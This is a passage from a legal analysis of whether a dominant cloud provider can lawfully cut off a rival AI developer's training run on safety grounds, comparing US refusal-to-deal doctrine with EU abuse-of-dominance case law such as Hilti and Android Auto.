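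The Ninth Circuit said a plaintiff must prove that excluding competitors was the only conceivable purpose of the sacrifice. Taken literally, this would protect almost any monopolist that could name another purpose. The Seventh Circuit was less strict in *Viamedia v. Comcast* (2020), holding that a plaintiff does not have to rule out every legitimate reason before it has had a chance to gather evidence.

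### Duke Energy and the timing of a termination

The most important recent ruling for a supplier that ends a contract comes from the Fourth Circuit. Duke Energy, the main power company in the Carolinas, agreed in 2017 to connect a plant that its new competitor NTE planned to build in Reidsville, North Carolina. The two companies were also competing to supply the city of Fayetteville, which needed about 500 megawatts. Duke cancelled the agreement in 2019. NTE claimed that the cancellation and a discount Duke offered Fayetteville were both part of a campaign to keep NTE out of the market.

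In *NTE Carolinas II LLC v. Duke Energy Carolinas LLC* (2024), the Fourth Circuit reversed a trial judge's decision to rule for Duke without a trial. Carolina Journal's *Appeals Court rules against Duke Energy in competition for Fayetteville's business* quotes Judge Paul Niemeyer as writing that the evidence could support a finding that Duke "timed its unilateral termination" to achieve anticompetitive ends. He added that the court did not need to decide whether the termination would have been illegal by itself, because a jury could consider it together with the rest of Duke's conduct.

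Both sides have treated the ruling as a large change. The American Antitrust Institute, which had supported NTE, called it a resounding victory on the standard for refusals to deal. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024), a business group, complained that the court had created an unworkable standard that no other circuit used. The Chamber's *NTE Carolinas II LLC v. Duke Energy Carolinas LLC* explains that it had wanted the court to allow liability only where a company had no pro-competitive justification for ending a profitable relationship. NTE Carolinas (2025) later told the Supreme Court that the Fourth Circuit had found two independently unlawful acts for a jury to consider, one of them a refusal to deal, though Judge Niemeyer's wording is more cautious.

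Carolina Journal's *Supreme Court will not hear Duke Energy's appeal in anti-monopoly case* reports that the Court declined to hear the appeal, as Solicitor General John Sauer, the federal government's lawyer before the Court, had urged in December 2025. The refusal sets no precedent, but it leaves the Fourth Circuit's ruling in place, so a supplier in the Carolinas or Virginia, where there are a great many data centres, has to take that court's approach seriously.

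If C stops L's run in the same month that both companies are bidding for a large customer, and offers that customer a special discount, a jury in the Fourth Circuit could consider these acts together. C would be safer if its sales staff had no part in the decision to cut L off and did not use the cutoff to win business.

### Why ending a contract is riskier than never signing one

If C had turned L away at the start, L would have had no earlier dealings to show that the business was profitable. Once C has signed, the contract provides much of L's evidence. It proves that C was willing to sell and records a price C accepted. It also makes it easier for a court to order C to resume service, because the judge can use terms the two companies have already negotiated.

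This gives a cautious supplier a reason to avoid the developers it is worried about, even though accepting and monitoring them might do more good. A short contract solves only part of the problem. Ski Co. and Highlands renegotiated their ticket each season, and Ski Co. still lost in court after it let the arrangement lapse. C could reasonably fear that a court would treat a refusal to renew the same way.

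Refusing a developer from the start also carries some legal risk. Otter Tail had never sold wholesale power to the new municipal systems, but it lost its case because it supplied other customers and not them. A monopolist that rents clusters to everyone except developers of competing models would face a similar argument, at least in a court that still gives *Otter Tail* full weight.

### Whether a safety cutoff counts as profit sacrifice

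Assume that C has monopoly power over large clusters and sincerely believes that L's run is dangerous. L could still try to build an antitrust case from the following premises:

1. C rented computing power to L by choice and made money from it.
2. C lost money in the short term by stopping.
3. That loss makes sense only as a way of weakening L.
4. C still rents similar clusters to similar developers.
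5. Weakening L gives C a monopoly or protects one that it already has.

L should be able to show easily that the contract was voluntary and profitable, because under *Trinko* a court can presume that voluntary dealing is profitable. C could reply that it rented out the cluster below cost, perhaps because it also owned shares in L and expected to make its return on them. That might be true of some of the investment deals that the FTC staff studied, but C would have to prove it with its own accounts.

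C has a stronger argument about the size of the loss. Suppose L pays $100 million a month, and C saves $20 million a month in electricity and other costs while the cluster is idle. C then loses $80 million for each idle month. In a chip shortage, C might find a new tenant within a month, so its total loss would be $80 million. SpaceX's statement to the US securities regulator that it could easily replace Anthropic as a customer would support C's argument.

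The loss may disappear once a court counts C's sales of its own model. If L's former customers bring C an extra $30 million of profit a month from the start, C recovers the $80 million within three months. The Tenth Circuit counted Microsoft's gains from Office in the same way. The faster C takes L's customers, the weaker L's claim becomes, which is an odd result. Courts have not said how many months count as the short term, so the outcome would be harder to predict if C needed two years to recover its money.

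A sincere safety motive complicates the claim that only exclusion can explain the loss. C gives up a large contract and expects nothing in return except that the dangerous run will stop. Financially, this looks the same as an attempt to destroy L, because C's cloud revenue falls, a competitor suffers, and only C's income from its own model later improves. If a court considers only money, C's loss is "irrational but for its tendency to harm competition", since C did not expect to profit from safety.

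C has two answers. First, the Ninth Circuit's test requires exclusion to be the only conceivable purpose, and preventing harm is another purpose, if the court believes C. Second, C can estimate what the danger could cost it. If L's model helped somebody carry out an attack, C might be sued, lose customers who no longer trusted it, or face new regulation, and a company can sensibly give up $80 million to avoid a larger loss. This second answer resembles the ordinary business reasons that courts already accept, though it would be more convincing if C had written down its estimate before the cutoff. Most judges would probably accept one of these answers from a supplier they thought was honest, but no appellate court appears to have ruled on a refusal to deal based on the danger of an AI model.

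L will say that C singled it out, so C's treatment of other developers matters. C will answer that L differed from its other customers because none of them was doing anything as dangerous. That answer fails if another customer, or C itself, is training a model with the same abilities. Qualcomm benefited from applying one policy to all its rivals, and C would likewise benefit from applying one threshold to everyone.

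L's weakest premise is probably that the cutoff creates or protects a monopoly. C's power is in computing clusters, but L competes with it in selling models. The Supreme Court said in *Trinko* that a company using power in one market to gain an advantage in another breaks section 2 only if there is a dangerous probability that it will monopolise the second market. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and others all sell frontier models, so C would be unlikely to monopolise that market by removing L. If L really was about to build data centres and rent them out, it could argue instead that the cutoff protected C's power over clusters.

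On ordinary facts, then, L would probably lose even if C were a monopolist. Its chances would improve if C left the cluster empty for months and rejected reasonable offers from L. Highlands had offered to pay an independent accounting firm to count skiers, and Ski Co. refused because it could not "control" the audit. If L offered to pay for an outside evaluation of its model while the run was suspended, and C refused without a good reason, L's lawyers would certainly compare that refusal to Ski Co.'s.

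### Anthropic and Windsurf

An AI company has already cut a customer's supply for openly competitive reasons. In June 2025 Anthropic withdrew most of Windsurf's direct access to its Claude models. Windsurf makes an AI tool for programmers, and its chief executive, Varun Mohan, said it had received less than a week's notice. News organisations had reported that OpenAI, Anthropic's main competitor, was about to buy Windsurf for around $3 billion. Jared Kaplan, one of Anthropic's founders, said publicly that it would be odd for Anthropic to sell Claude to OpenAI. He also said Anthropic was short of computing power and wanted to keep it for customers who would stay.

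Kaplan's first reason is close to what the Ski Co. official told Highlands, but Ski Co. had monopoly power in Aspen. Anthropic would have been very hard to portray as a monopolist, because Windsurf could still offer its users models from OpenAI and Google, and users with their own Anthropic accounts could still connect to Claude through Windsurf. Anthropic therefore did not legally need a good reason. Even if Anthropic had been a monopolist, the shortage meant that it could sell the same capacity to other customers, so Windsurf would have had trouble proving that Anthropic lost money by cutting it off.

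OpenAI's purchase of Windsurf fell through in July 2025. Google hired Windsurf's leaders, Cognition then bought the rest of the company, and Anthropic restored Windsurf's access. The episode counts against the view that suppliers need a safety reason to cut off an AI customer. A supplier without monopoly power gains no protection under section 2 by citing safety when its real reason is commercial, and doing so makes its later safety claims harder to believe.

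### Whether the rule should be this narrow

One argument for letting suppliers refuse to deal is that forced sharing can discourage investment. C spent billions on its cluster, and it might have spent less if it had expected courts to make it share. L might also decide not to build its own data centre if it could demand space in C's. The Supreme Court added in *Trinko* that forced sharing would require judges to act as "central planners", setting prices and quantities, and that making competitors negotiate could lead to collusion. The Tenth Circuit also valued a clear rule because it helps companies plan.

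Michael Kades, then a senior official in the Justice Department's Antitrust Division, thought that defendants were reading far too much into the case. In *Deputy Assistant Attorney General Michael Kades of the Antitrust Division Delivers Remarks* (2023), he said that lawyers liked to quote the right to choose one's customers but omit the qualifier "as a general matter". In his view, the question is still whether the monopolist aimed to gain or keep a monopoly, and many kinds of evidence can show this. He criticised a trial judge for requiring previous dealing, continued sales to others and a short-term loss with no other conceivable explanation before Facebook could be liable. He argued that *Otter Tail* would fail that test, and that the government's case that led to the break-up of AT&T might too.

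Kades is persuasive about *Otter Tail*, because the Court in *Trinko* discussed that decision with approval and did not overrule it. His argument about technology fits computing power less well. He said that digital platforms cost less to build than the old telephone network and that connecting a rival to them is often cheap, but a frontier cluster costs billions, and nobody else can use a chip that C gives to L. The federal appeals court in Washington upheld the dismissal of the Facebook case in April 2023. The speech is now in the Justice Department's archive, so it is not evidence of the department's current view.

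Hovenkamp (2022), a law professor, proposes a rule in *The Antitrust Duty to Deal in the Age of Big Tech* that would treat C differently from Verizon. He imagines a company that owns the only satellites able to provide fast internet in rural areas. If it refuses to let a rival internet provider use them, it protects its original monopoly. Hovenkamp calls this a primary refusal and would normally allow it, because a duty to share would take away the reward for building the satellites. If the company instead blocks every internet telephone service except its own, he calls this a secondary refusal, because the harm falls in a neighbouring market. A court could forbid this without taking away the company's satellite monopoly or the income from it.

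Under these definitions, cutting off L is a secondary refusal. If a court made C serve L, C would still own the cluster and receive rent for it. Hovenkamp would let L win by showing that C had closed off an appreciable part of the market for models, without the proof of sacrifice that courts now require. This seems a more sensible way to separate harmful refusals from harmless ones than asking how quickly C recovered $80 million. But it is only a proposal, and it does not fully answer the investment objection, because C may have built the cluster partly to give its own model an advantage.

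The worry about courts as planners is also stronger in a safety case than Hovenkamp's telephone example suggests. A judge could take the price and the number of chips from the old contract, but if C agreed to resume service once L had made the run safe, the two companies might return to court every few weeks to argue about whether L had done enough. Judges can order a company to deal with competitors after it has broken the law in other ways. After a jury found Google liable for how it ran its app store, the Ninth Circuit in 2025 upheld an order that made it distribute competing stores, but that order did not require a judge to decide whether a model was dangerous.

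### Section 5 of the FTC Act and state law

The FTC can challenge more conduct than private plaintiffs can. Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act forbids "unfair methods of competition", and the Supreme Court has accepted that this can include conduct that the Sherman Act allows. In a November 2022 policy statement, the FTC said it did not always have to define a market or prove market power. On that reading, it could challenge a cutoff by a supplier far too small to be liable under section 2 of the Sherman Act.

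L could not use this power itself, because only the FTC can enforce section 5. An FTC order would require C to change its conduct but would not award L damages. Courts have also limited the FTC when it tried to go beyond the Sherman Act. In *Official Airline Guides v. FTC* (1980), a federal appeals court threw out an order against a publisher of flight schedules that had treated small airlines unfairly. The publisher did not compete with the airlines, and the court relied on *Colgate*. Four years later, in *Du Pont v. FTC*, the same court said that the agency needed some sign of oppressive conduct, such as an anticompetitive purpose or the lack of an independent legitimate reason, and a sincere safety concern would be such a reason.

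The FTC has continued to use section 5 since Andrew Ferguson became chairman in January 2025, but mostly for other problems. In September 2025 it acted against a pet cremation company whose contracts stopped workers from joining competitors. The case most similar to a cutoff is its lawsuit against the tractor maker Deere, which it accuses of giving full repair software only to Deere's own dealers. The FTC filed that case under section 2 as well as section 5, days before Ferguson took over. He had voted against filing it, but the agency continued it under his leadership. Neither case is evidence that the FTC would use section 5 alone against a small cloud provider that stopped serving one developer, particularly if the provider had evidence of danger.

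California law may be a more practical route for L, since many AI companies are based there. Farella Braun + Martel note that companies losing access to a platform often sue under the state's Unfair Competition Law, which can cover conduct that "violates the policy or spirit" of antitrust law. In *Epic Games v. Apple*, Epic lost its federal claims but won an order under this statute against Apple's rules on how apps could direct users to other payment methods. A plain refusal to deal is harder to challenge, because California courts have held that conduct protected by *Colgate* is not unfair under the statute. L would have a stronger claim if C had attached a condition to its service, such as L no longer selling to some of C's customers.

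## Cutting off an existing customer in European Union law

Since the 1970s, EU courts have ruled against dominant suppliers that stopped serving existing customers. The courts hold that a dominant company has a special responsibility not to distort competition. We assume from here on that Cloud C is dominant, probably in a market for large training clusters.

The European Commission's 2026 Guidelines set out two tests for a company that withholds an input. The strict test covers a refusal to supply, meaning a refusal to share an input that the company owns and developed solely for its own use. The customer wins only if the input is indispensable and the refusal could eliminate all effective competition from that customer. The general test covers access restrictions, meaning other ways of denying, hindering or delaying access, and does not require the customer to prove either condition. Developer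 L would probably lose under the strict test but has a fair chance under the general one.

### *Bronner* and the strict test

Oscar Bronner published *Der Standard*, a small Austrian daily newspaper. A much larger publisher, Mediaprint, ran the only nationwide service that delivered newspapers to homes early in the morning. Bronner offered to pay Mediaprint to deliver his paper too, but Mediaprint refused.

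In *Bronner* (1998), the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, found no abuse on these facts. Bronner could reach readers by post or through shops and kiosks, even if those worked less well, and nothing stopped other publishers from setting up their own delivery service. He would have had to show that a second service would be unprofitable even for a publisher with about as many readers as Mediaprint, not just that his own paper was too small to pay for one.

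The Court was strict because forced sharing interferes with a company's property rights and freedom of contract. Like the US Supreme Court in *Trinko*, it also worried that forced sharing could discourage investment.

The Commission now treats an input as indispensable if the customer cannot realistically duplicate it, cannot get an equivalent elsewhere, and needs it to enter the market or stay there. The claim normally fails if a substitute exists, even a worse or more expensive one. The time needed to duplicate the input also counts. That would help L during a chip shortage, but L would still have to explain why no other cloud could take it as a customer.

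L would also have to show that the cutoff could eliminate it as an effective competitor. L would not count as one if it kept only a few customers in a niche. But if L could keep selling its current model from another cloud, the cutoff would only delay it. C would therefore probably win under the strict test unless it was nearly the only source of large clusters.

### Customers who already had a supply

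Two older cases help L more because in both the supplier cut off an existing customer. Commercial Solvents, a New York company, had a world monopoly in the raw material for aminobutanol, a chemical used to make a tuberculosis drug. It also owned 51 percent of the Italian company Istituto, according to Quimbee's *Instituto Chemioterapico Italiano SpA v. European Community Commission*. Istituto resold aminobutanol to Zoja, an Italian drug maker, from 1966 to 1970.

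In the spring of 1970 Zoja cancelled many of its outstanding orders for aminobutanol. When it tried to order again at the end of the year, Commercial Solvents replied that none was available. Commercial Solvents had decided to make the finished drug itself. Zoja looked for aminobutanol on the world market, but every source it found traced back to Commercial Solvents.

In *Commercial Solvents v Commission* (1974), the European Court of Justice held that a dominant company may not keep a raw material for its own products if this risks eliminating a customer that competes with them. The Commission had fined Commercial Solvents and a second company and ordered them to supply the customer, Zoja, with specified amounts, according to an editorial note in *Refusal by a Dominant Firm to Sell Raw Materials* (1974).

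The companies argued that Zoja itself had ended the supply by cancelling. The Court thought this irrelevant, because Commercial Solvents would have stopped selling anyway when the contract ran out. C therefore cannot escape Article 102 just by waiting for L's contract to expire. Being American does not exempt a supplier either, since the Court treated the New York parent and its Italian subsidiary as one company.

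C would answer that Zoja had no alternative supplier. In *Bronner*, the Court said that the chemical was indispensable to Zoja's business and that the refusal was likely to eliminate all competition from Zoja. On that reading, *Commercial Solvents* does not help a customer that has alternatives.

In *United Brands v Commission* (1978), the Court of Justice held that a dominant company cannot cut off a long-standing customer who follows regular commercial practice and places ordinary orders. United Brands sold Chiquita bananas to Olesen, a Danish company that ripened and distributed them. In 1973 Olesen took part in an advertising campaign for Dole, a competing brand, and United Brands stopped supplying it for 16 months. The Court ruled against United Brands even though Olesen still had Dole bananas to sell. It accepted that United Brands could take reasonable steps to protect its business,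 but found that this step was disproportionate and would have discouraged other distributors from promoting rival brands.

Olesen was a distributor that had other suppliers, while Zoja competed with its supplier and had no other source. L competes with C and may have other suppliers, so neither case quite covers L's situation.

### Android Auto

A case closer to L's began in 2018, when the Italian energy company Enel launched JuicePass, an app for finding and reserving charging stations for electric cars. Enel asked Google to make it work with Android Auto, which shows phone apps on a car's screen. Google refused, at first because it had built templates only for media and messaging apps, and later because of security concerns and the need to ration its engineers' time. The Italian competition authority fined Google more than €102 million.

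According to Van Bael & Bellis (2025), Google mainly argued that JuicePass did not need Android Auto. More and more drivers were using the app without it, and competing apps were also growing without it.

The Court of Justice accepted that Android Auto was not indispensable but ruled that Google could still have committed an abuse. According to the press release on the ruling, the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment of the Court in Case C-233/23* (2025), the indispensability requirement does not apply when a company has developed a platform "with a view to enabling third-party undertakings to use it". The owner's property, freedom of contract and incentive to invest do not then justify the requirement. It was enough that Android Auto made Enel's app more attractive and that the refusal could hinder competition, even if Enel and its competitors had stayed in the market and grown.

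Google could lawfully refuse if access would compromise the platform's security or integrity, or if it was technically impossible. Otherwise Google had to build a template within a reasonable time, and it could charge an appropriate price.

The Italian Council of State then applied the ruling to the facts. Conventus Law's *The Administrative Court of Appeal has confirmed the AGCM's decision* reports that in October 2025 the court upheld the finding of abuse but ordered the authority to recalculate the fine. Google had kept JuicePass off Android Auto through 2020 and the first months of 2021, while sales of electric cars were growing fast, and the judges found that this was likely to limit Enel's ability to build its user base. L could make a similar argument if a delay made it miss a generation of models. Rival AI assistants had a comparable complaint when Meta shut them out of WhatsApp.

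### Why the general test probably covers cloud capacity

C built its commercial cloud to rent it to other companies, so it did not develop the cloud solely for itself, even if it also trains its own models on the same machines. The Court also held in the Android Auto case that a company which already admits some third parties does not fundamentally change its business by admitting others, as Skadden's *CJEU Ruling Supports Third-Party Access to Dominant Digital Platforms* (2025) explains. C would change its business even less by continuing to serve L, which is already a customer.

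Google gave up little when one more app appeared on car screens, whereas C gives up the chips it rents to L. This difference may matter when C explains why it needed the chips back, but it probably does not bring back the strict test. The Commission applies its rules to inputs of any kind, including goods, services and infrastructure. In a December 2025 case about fuel pipelines and depots, the Court also asked who the input was developed for.

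In that case, *Lukoil Bulgaria*, the Court of Justice of the European Union also settled what it means to own an input, the other requirement of the strict test. The company must have full autonomy to decide who gets access, according to the Court's *Monthly Case Law Digest* (2026). If the company bought the input at a competitive price, the Court treats it as having developed the input itself. So C could still rely on the strict test if it bought a data centre from a bankrupt competitor in a competitive sale.

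However, C would not have that autonomy if "legislation, regulations or contracts" prohibited it from refusing access, according to the judgment as quoted by LexBlog. L could argue that its rental contract does prohibit this. For instance, SpaceX cannot cancel its agreements with Anthropic on notice before 2027, so for now it has arguably given up control over the capacity it promised. The argument becomes much weaker once the supplier can cancel on 90 days' notice. It also stretches the judgment, because the contract in *Lukoil Bulgaria* was a privatisation contract with the state, not an agreement with a customer.

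### A cluster built for the supplier's own training

Suppose instead that C built the cluster to train its own model, finished early and rented the machines to L. SpaceX's Colossus 1 has this history, although SpaceX is probably not dominant. C can argue that the strict test applies because it developed the cluster solely for its own use. L will reply that C opened the cluster to others when it signed the lease.

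Competition lawyers disagree about how much a partial opening matters. Pablo Ibáñez Colomo, a law professor, argues in Chillin'Competition's *What Lukoil means for the refusal to deal doctrines* (2026) that the Android Auto ruling changed the law. Under the new approach, Bronner would not have needed to prove indispensability, because Mediaprint was already delivering another publisher's newspaper when it refused Bronner, so its delivery service was not solely for its own use either. One of Google's in-house lawyers, who worked on the Android Auto case, made the same point in a comment below the post. If they are right, a single lease could move C's cluster to the general test.

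Luc Peeperkorn, a former Commission official, replied that the other newspaper had bought printing and delivery together from Mediaprint, while Bronner wanted only home delivery. He thought that in earlier telecoms cases the Court had already limited the strict test to new requests, because a company that has been supplying others evidently had a commercial reason to do so. He also suggested that the strict test might still apply if a platform's owner proved that it had invested in order to keep the platform for itself.

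Peeperkorn's reasoning helps both sides, because C invested for itself but later supplied L. His point about earlier supply seems stronger for an existing tenant. The Commission's first example of an abusive access restriction is a dominant company disrupting supply to existing customers who compete with it, and in that example the Commission does not ask why the company created the input. The telecoms cases support his point less than he implies, because in the best known, *Slovak Telekom*, regulation had already obliged the company to share its network.

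C's best reply is that if it rents out spare chips for six months and then has to keep renting them out, it may leave them switched off next time, and small developers would lose a source of computing power. A court could take account of this by letting C reclaim the cluster at the end of a short lease. But Commercial Solvents lost its case even though it also wanted its product back for its own use.

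Most of the evidence would come from C's files. Investment papers that mention only C's own models would support the strict test, and a later expansion paid for by tenants would weaken the case for it. SpaceX could cite its statement to investors that it may reallocate capacity to its own projects, while Anthropic could cite the size of its spending commitment, which looks much more like an established rental business than the temporary use of spare machines. The general test would probably apply to a cluster that L has been renting for a year or two, but no EU court appears to have decided such a case.

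### Whether the cutoff is competition on the merits

Under the general test, the conduct must both depart from competition on the merits and be capable of excluding competitors. Competition on the merits means winning customers through things like lower prices, better quality or more choice. Cutting off L does not make C's own model cheaper or better.

The Commission considers it important whether a company used resources that it has because it is dominant, such as C's control of scarce clusters. It also matters whether C favoured itself, for instance by stopping L's run while continuing a similar run of its own. Internal messages about taking L's customers would count against C, but a sincere wish to compete fairly would not by itself clear it. C also could not defend itself by showing that smaller clouds had dropped customers in the same way, because a dominant company may have to avoid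 conduct that is lawful for others.

C's position is worse if it breaks its contract with L, because the Commission lists failure to honour contractual obligations on access among its examples of possible abuse. Breaking rules in another area of law is also a strong sign of a departure from competition on the merits if it harms competition, so a breach of the EU's cloud-switching rules could be evidence in a case under Article 102.

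A single published threshold would help C here too, because it would make favouritism hard to show. But C would still have used its control over scarce computing power to stop a competitor. The Commission would probably consider the danger itself under objective justification, which C would have to prove.

C could also make its position much worse by how it carried out the cutoff. In 2008 Lithuania's state railway tore up 19 kilometres of track that a large customer might have used to switch to a Latvian competitor. The Commission now lists actively dismantling infrastructure that a competitor relies on as conduct that is harmful by its very nature, and considers it very unlikely that a company could justify it. Cutting off L's access would leave the cluster intact. Deleting the only copies of L's half-trained model, which C could keep safe at very little cost, would be closer to tearing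 up the track, although the model is L's own data and not infrastructure.

### Whether the cutoff could exclude L

L must show that the cutoff could make it harder for L to compete, and that this possibility is more than hypothetical. It does not have to prove that it lost customers or that C made money from the cutoff. The effect can be in the market for models even though C is dominant only in the market for clusters.

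Suppose L has 5 percent of sales of frontier models. Its training run had four months left, and the cutoff delays its next model by another six months, during which two competitors release better models. L can argue that C limited its growth. C cannot answer simply that several other developers remain, because the Commission recognises that a competitor with a small share may be important if it is particularly innovative. But L's case would be weak if the run was a minor experiment or if an equivalent cluster was available the next day.

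The Commission judges the effect of a company's conduct on the facts at the time the company acted. It does not accept that competitors' later success in limiting the damage disproves the risk. If L happens to find a new cluster after two weeks, it may have a smaller claim for damages, but C could still have committed an abuse. C therefore needs to find out what alternatives L has before cutting L off.

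### Is a dangerous training run an ordinary order?

The Commission's example about existing customers covers only those who abide by regular commercial practices and whose orders are "in no way out of the ordinary". C might argue that an order for computing power to train a dangerous model is out of the ordinary.

In *Sot. Lélos v GlaxoSmithKline* (2008), a drug company had stopped filling Greek wholesalers' orders because they were exporting its medicines to countries with higher prices. The Court of Justice held that the company could not refuse ordinary orders to stop the exports, but could protect itself against unusually large ones. A national court had to compare the orders with the needs of the Greek market and with the company's earlier dealings with the wholesalers. A wholesaler's intention to export the medicines did not by itself stop an order from being ordinary.

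By that standard, L's order is ordinary if it uses about as many chips as before, in the way the contract provides for. A sudden request for ten times as many chips would not be ordinary, whether or not the model was dangerous.

C has a better argument that L did not abide by regular commercial practices. Training a competing model is not irregular in itself, just as Olesen's promotion of Dole did not justify United Brands cutting it off. Lying about the purpose of a run or disabling monitoring L had agreed to would be irregular. So would training a type of model the contract clearly forbids, at least if the same rule is common among other clouds. A prohibition C invented for L alone would be less convincing. The Commission also treats unfair conditions of access as a possible abuse.

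If L has been open and has kept to its contract, its run probably still counts as an ordinary order despite the danger. The rule then applies, and C has to defend the cutoff on safety grounds.

### Whether the Guidelines go beyond the case law

Two large law firms have criticised the Guidelines as too favourable to intervention. Freshfields' *European Commission's new Guidelines for assessing exclusionary abuses of dominance* (2026) calls them "not, in practice, a neutral summary" of the case law, because the Commission concentrated on the judgments that make enforcement easier. White & Case's *European Commission softens its presumption-based approach in its final guidelines* (2026) welcomes several changes since the 2024 draft, but still finds the standard for proving exclusion relatively low, particularly for conduct that does not involve prices, a category that includes cutoffs.

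Freshfields' main example is the equally efficient competitor, an imaginary rival with the same costs as the dominant company but without its dominance. On one view of the law, a practice should be abusive only if it could exclude such a rival. Freshfields accuses the Commission of reading the judgments very selectively to play this principle down.

The Commission replies that it is mostly restating the case law. It points out that in a range of non-pricing cases, the courts have not required proof that an equally efficient competitor could be excluded. In July 2026 the Court of Justice held in *Google Android* that a comparison with an equally efficient competitor was neither possible nor sensible in that case. The comparison would not help much with a cutoff either, since even the most efficient developer cannot train a model without chips.

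The Commission has the stronger argument about inputs that a company has opened to others. The Court said in *Android Auto* that indispensability was not required, and even critics of that ruling accept that it changed the law. The Commission has a weaker argument for its example of cutting off an existing customer. It cites *Commercial Solvents*, where the customer had no alternative, and *Lélos*, where the purpose was to block exports. Neither judgment shows that a dominant company must keep supplying a competitor that could go elsewhere. A court could therefore accept most of the Guidelines and still reject that example as too broad.

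### The same cutoff under American and EU law

Suppose C has 70 percent of the market for large clusters in both the United States and the EU. C built its clusters to rent out and also trains its own models on them. L has rented one for two years at a price profitable to C, and has broken no rule. C says L's current training run is dangerous, ends the contract on 90 days' notice and finds a new tenant within a month. L needs six months to find another cluster, but keeps selling its existing model. Several other companies also sell frontier models.

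| Issue | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| C lost little money by ending the contract | Probably defeats L's claim | Does not defeat it, because L need not prove a sacrifice |
| L found another cluster after six months | Weakens any claim that C's cluster was essential | Does not defeat the claim under the general test |
| Other developers still sell frontier models | Makes it unlikely that C will monopolise that market | Does not excuse a cutoff that could hold L back |
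| C waited for the contractual notice period to end | Avoids a breach of contract, but does not settle the antitrust claim | Also leaves the claim open, as in *Commercial Solvents* |

L would probably lose in the United States without the court having to decide whether the run was dangerous. In the EU, L could probably establish an abuse unless C justified the cutoff, so the outcome could depend on C's evidence that the run was dangerous.

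The gap would be wider if C had only 45 percent of the market, because it would probably lack monopoly power in the United States but could still be dominant in the EU. If it were dominant, it would have to defend the cutoff there just as a company with 70 percent would.

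## Safety as a justification and how pretext is tested

In the best-known EU case on safety as a justification, a dominant company excluded competitors' nails and said they were dangerous. The company lost, and the court's reasoning is a serious obstacle for Cloud C.

### Hilti's nails

Hilti, based in Liechtenstein, makes nail guns for construction. An explosive cartridge in the gun drives each nail, so customers keep buying nails and the plastic strips that hold the cartridges. Two British companies, Eurofix and Bauco, sold nails that fitted Hilti's guns. Hilti had patents on the strips in most of the European Community and would not sell strips to some customers unless they also bought Hilti nails. It persuaded its Dutch distributor to stop supplying Eurofix with strips, and it refused to honour guarantees on guns used with other makers' nails. In December 1987 the European Commission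 fined Hilti six million ECU, the unit of account that preceded the euro.

Hilti admitted most of this conduct but said it was protecting users. It submitted technical reports that found defects in its competitors' nails, and legal opinions on a manufacturer's duty of care under English, German and French law.

Hilti lost in *Hilti AG v Commission of the European Communities* (1991). The Court of First Instance, which is now called the General Court and ranks below the Court of Justice, held that it is "clearly not the task" of a dominant company to eliminate products on its own initiative because it regards them, "rightly or wrongly", as dangerous. The words "rightly or wrongly" are the worst part for C, because they mean that Hilti could have lost even if the nails were unsafe.

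The Court of First Instance pointed out that Britain already had laws punishing the sale of dangerous products and authorities to enforce them. Hilti had never asked those authorities for a ruling. Its only explanation was that legal proceedings would have hurt Eurofix and Bauco more than its own measures did. The court rejected this. A ban on the nails would have taken nothing from the two companies that they had a right to, and Hilti could hardly have kept calling the nails dangerous if the authorities had refused to ban them.

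The Commission had also collected signs that Hilti cared more about its sales than about safety. Hilti told its salesmen not to put criticism of the competing nails in writing. It never contacted either competitor about its concerns or took basic steps to warn users, and it partly conceded that the competing nails were safe in many situations. However, the court's rule applies even when a company's safety concerns are sincere. Hilti's appeal concerned market definition and proof, so the Court of Justice did not review the ruling on safety when it dismissed the appeal in 1994.

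The same year, the Court of First Instance applied the rule to Tetra Pak, which made machines for filling drinks cartons and required customers to use only its own cartons in them. Tetra Pak argued that faulty cartons could endanger public health. The court answered that Tetra Pak could have given customers the specifications cartons had to meet, and could have relied on national safety laws if a competitor's cartons were still a risk.

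C has one good way to distinguish these cases. The judges in *Hilti* noted that laws against dangerous products existed, with authorities to enforce them, and reached their conclusion "in those circumstances". If no authority could stop a dangerous training run in time, much of the reason for the rule would disappear. The European Commission repeats the rule in its 2026 Guidelines without this condition, so C would probably have to make the argument to a court.

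Hilti, like C, withheld something of its own, the cartridge strips, and the nails were fired from Hilti's guns. This weakens an argument C might make, that it is only refusing to help build L's model, whereas Hilti tried to drive finished products off the market.

### What a dominant supplier has to prove

A dominant company can defend its conduct as necessary or as beneficial to consumers. Stopping L's run would not make C's cloud cheaper or better, so C would probably have to rely on necessity, which the Guidelines cover in paragraphs 207 to 211.

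C bears the burden of proof, partly because it is well placed to disclose the facts behind its decision. The European Commission requires "convincing arguments and evidence" and rejects claims that are vague, general or theoretical, or that rest only on the company's commercial interests. If C produces evidence, the Commission must assess whether it is good enough.

This standard is hard to meet for any supplier worried about a model that nobody has used yet, because the harm is still a prediction. A cloud company can usually see how many chips a customer is using and how much data is moving, but it can infer little from this about what the model can do. A research paper arguing that models of this size may be dangerous would probably count as general and theoretical. C would have a much stronger case with test results in which a saved copy of L's own model gave a novice working instructions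 for making a pathogen, but it may be unable to get such results without L's cooperation.

The cutoff must also be proportionate, and it is not if C could achieve the same aim in a way that restricts competition less. If C fears what people would do with the finished model, it could let the training continue on condition that an evaluator tests the model before L releases it. If the training itself is the danger, C could suspend the run and keep the data, and would need a further reason to terminate the contract.

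L can question whether the cutoff is necessary. If L can move the run to another cloud, the cutoff does not remove the danger and only delays a competitor. C can reply that the delay gives L time to fix the model or an authority time to examine it, but C would have to show that someone was likely to use the time that way. If L cannot move, the cutoff works much better as a safety measure but also does the most damage to L as a competitor, so C's safety argument and L's exclusion claim are both at their strongest.

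### Who decides what is dangerous

The European Commission accepts that conduct may be justified as necessary to protect a public interest, such as public health or product safety, if that interest is "genuine and objectively defined". According to footnote 432, an interest can qualify if it comes from legislation, soft law (official rules that are not legally binding) or an impartial standard-setting process.

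No court or authority appears to have applied this footnote to AI, so what follows is inference. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI looks like soft law. Independent experts drafted it to help developers comply with the EU AI Act, and developers choose whether to sign it. Its safety and security chapter covers severe risks, including help with biological weapons and loss of human control over a model. C could probably cite the code to show that preventing such harm is a genuine public aim.

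The code would help C less in showing that it was the right company to pursue that aim. It sets out what developers should do about their own models and gives cloud providers no power to police their customers. It also largely lets each developer set its own risk thresholds, so there may be no common limit for L to cross. The AI Act has its own supervisor, the Commission's AI Office, and the Guidelines state that it is not a dominant company's task to enforce other companies' compliance with the law. If C thinks L is ignoring the code, the Commission will ask why C did not report L to the AI Office.

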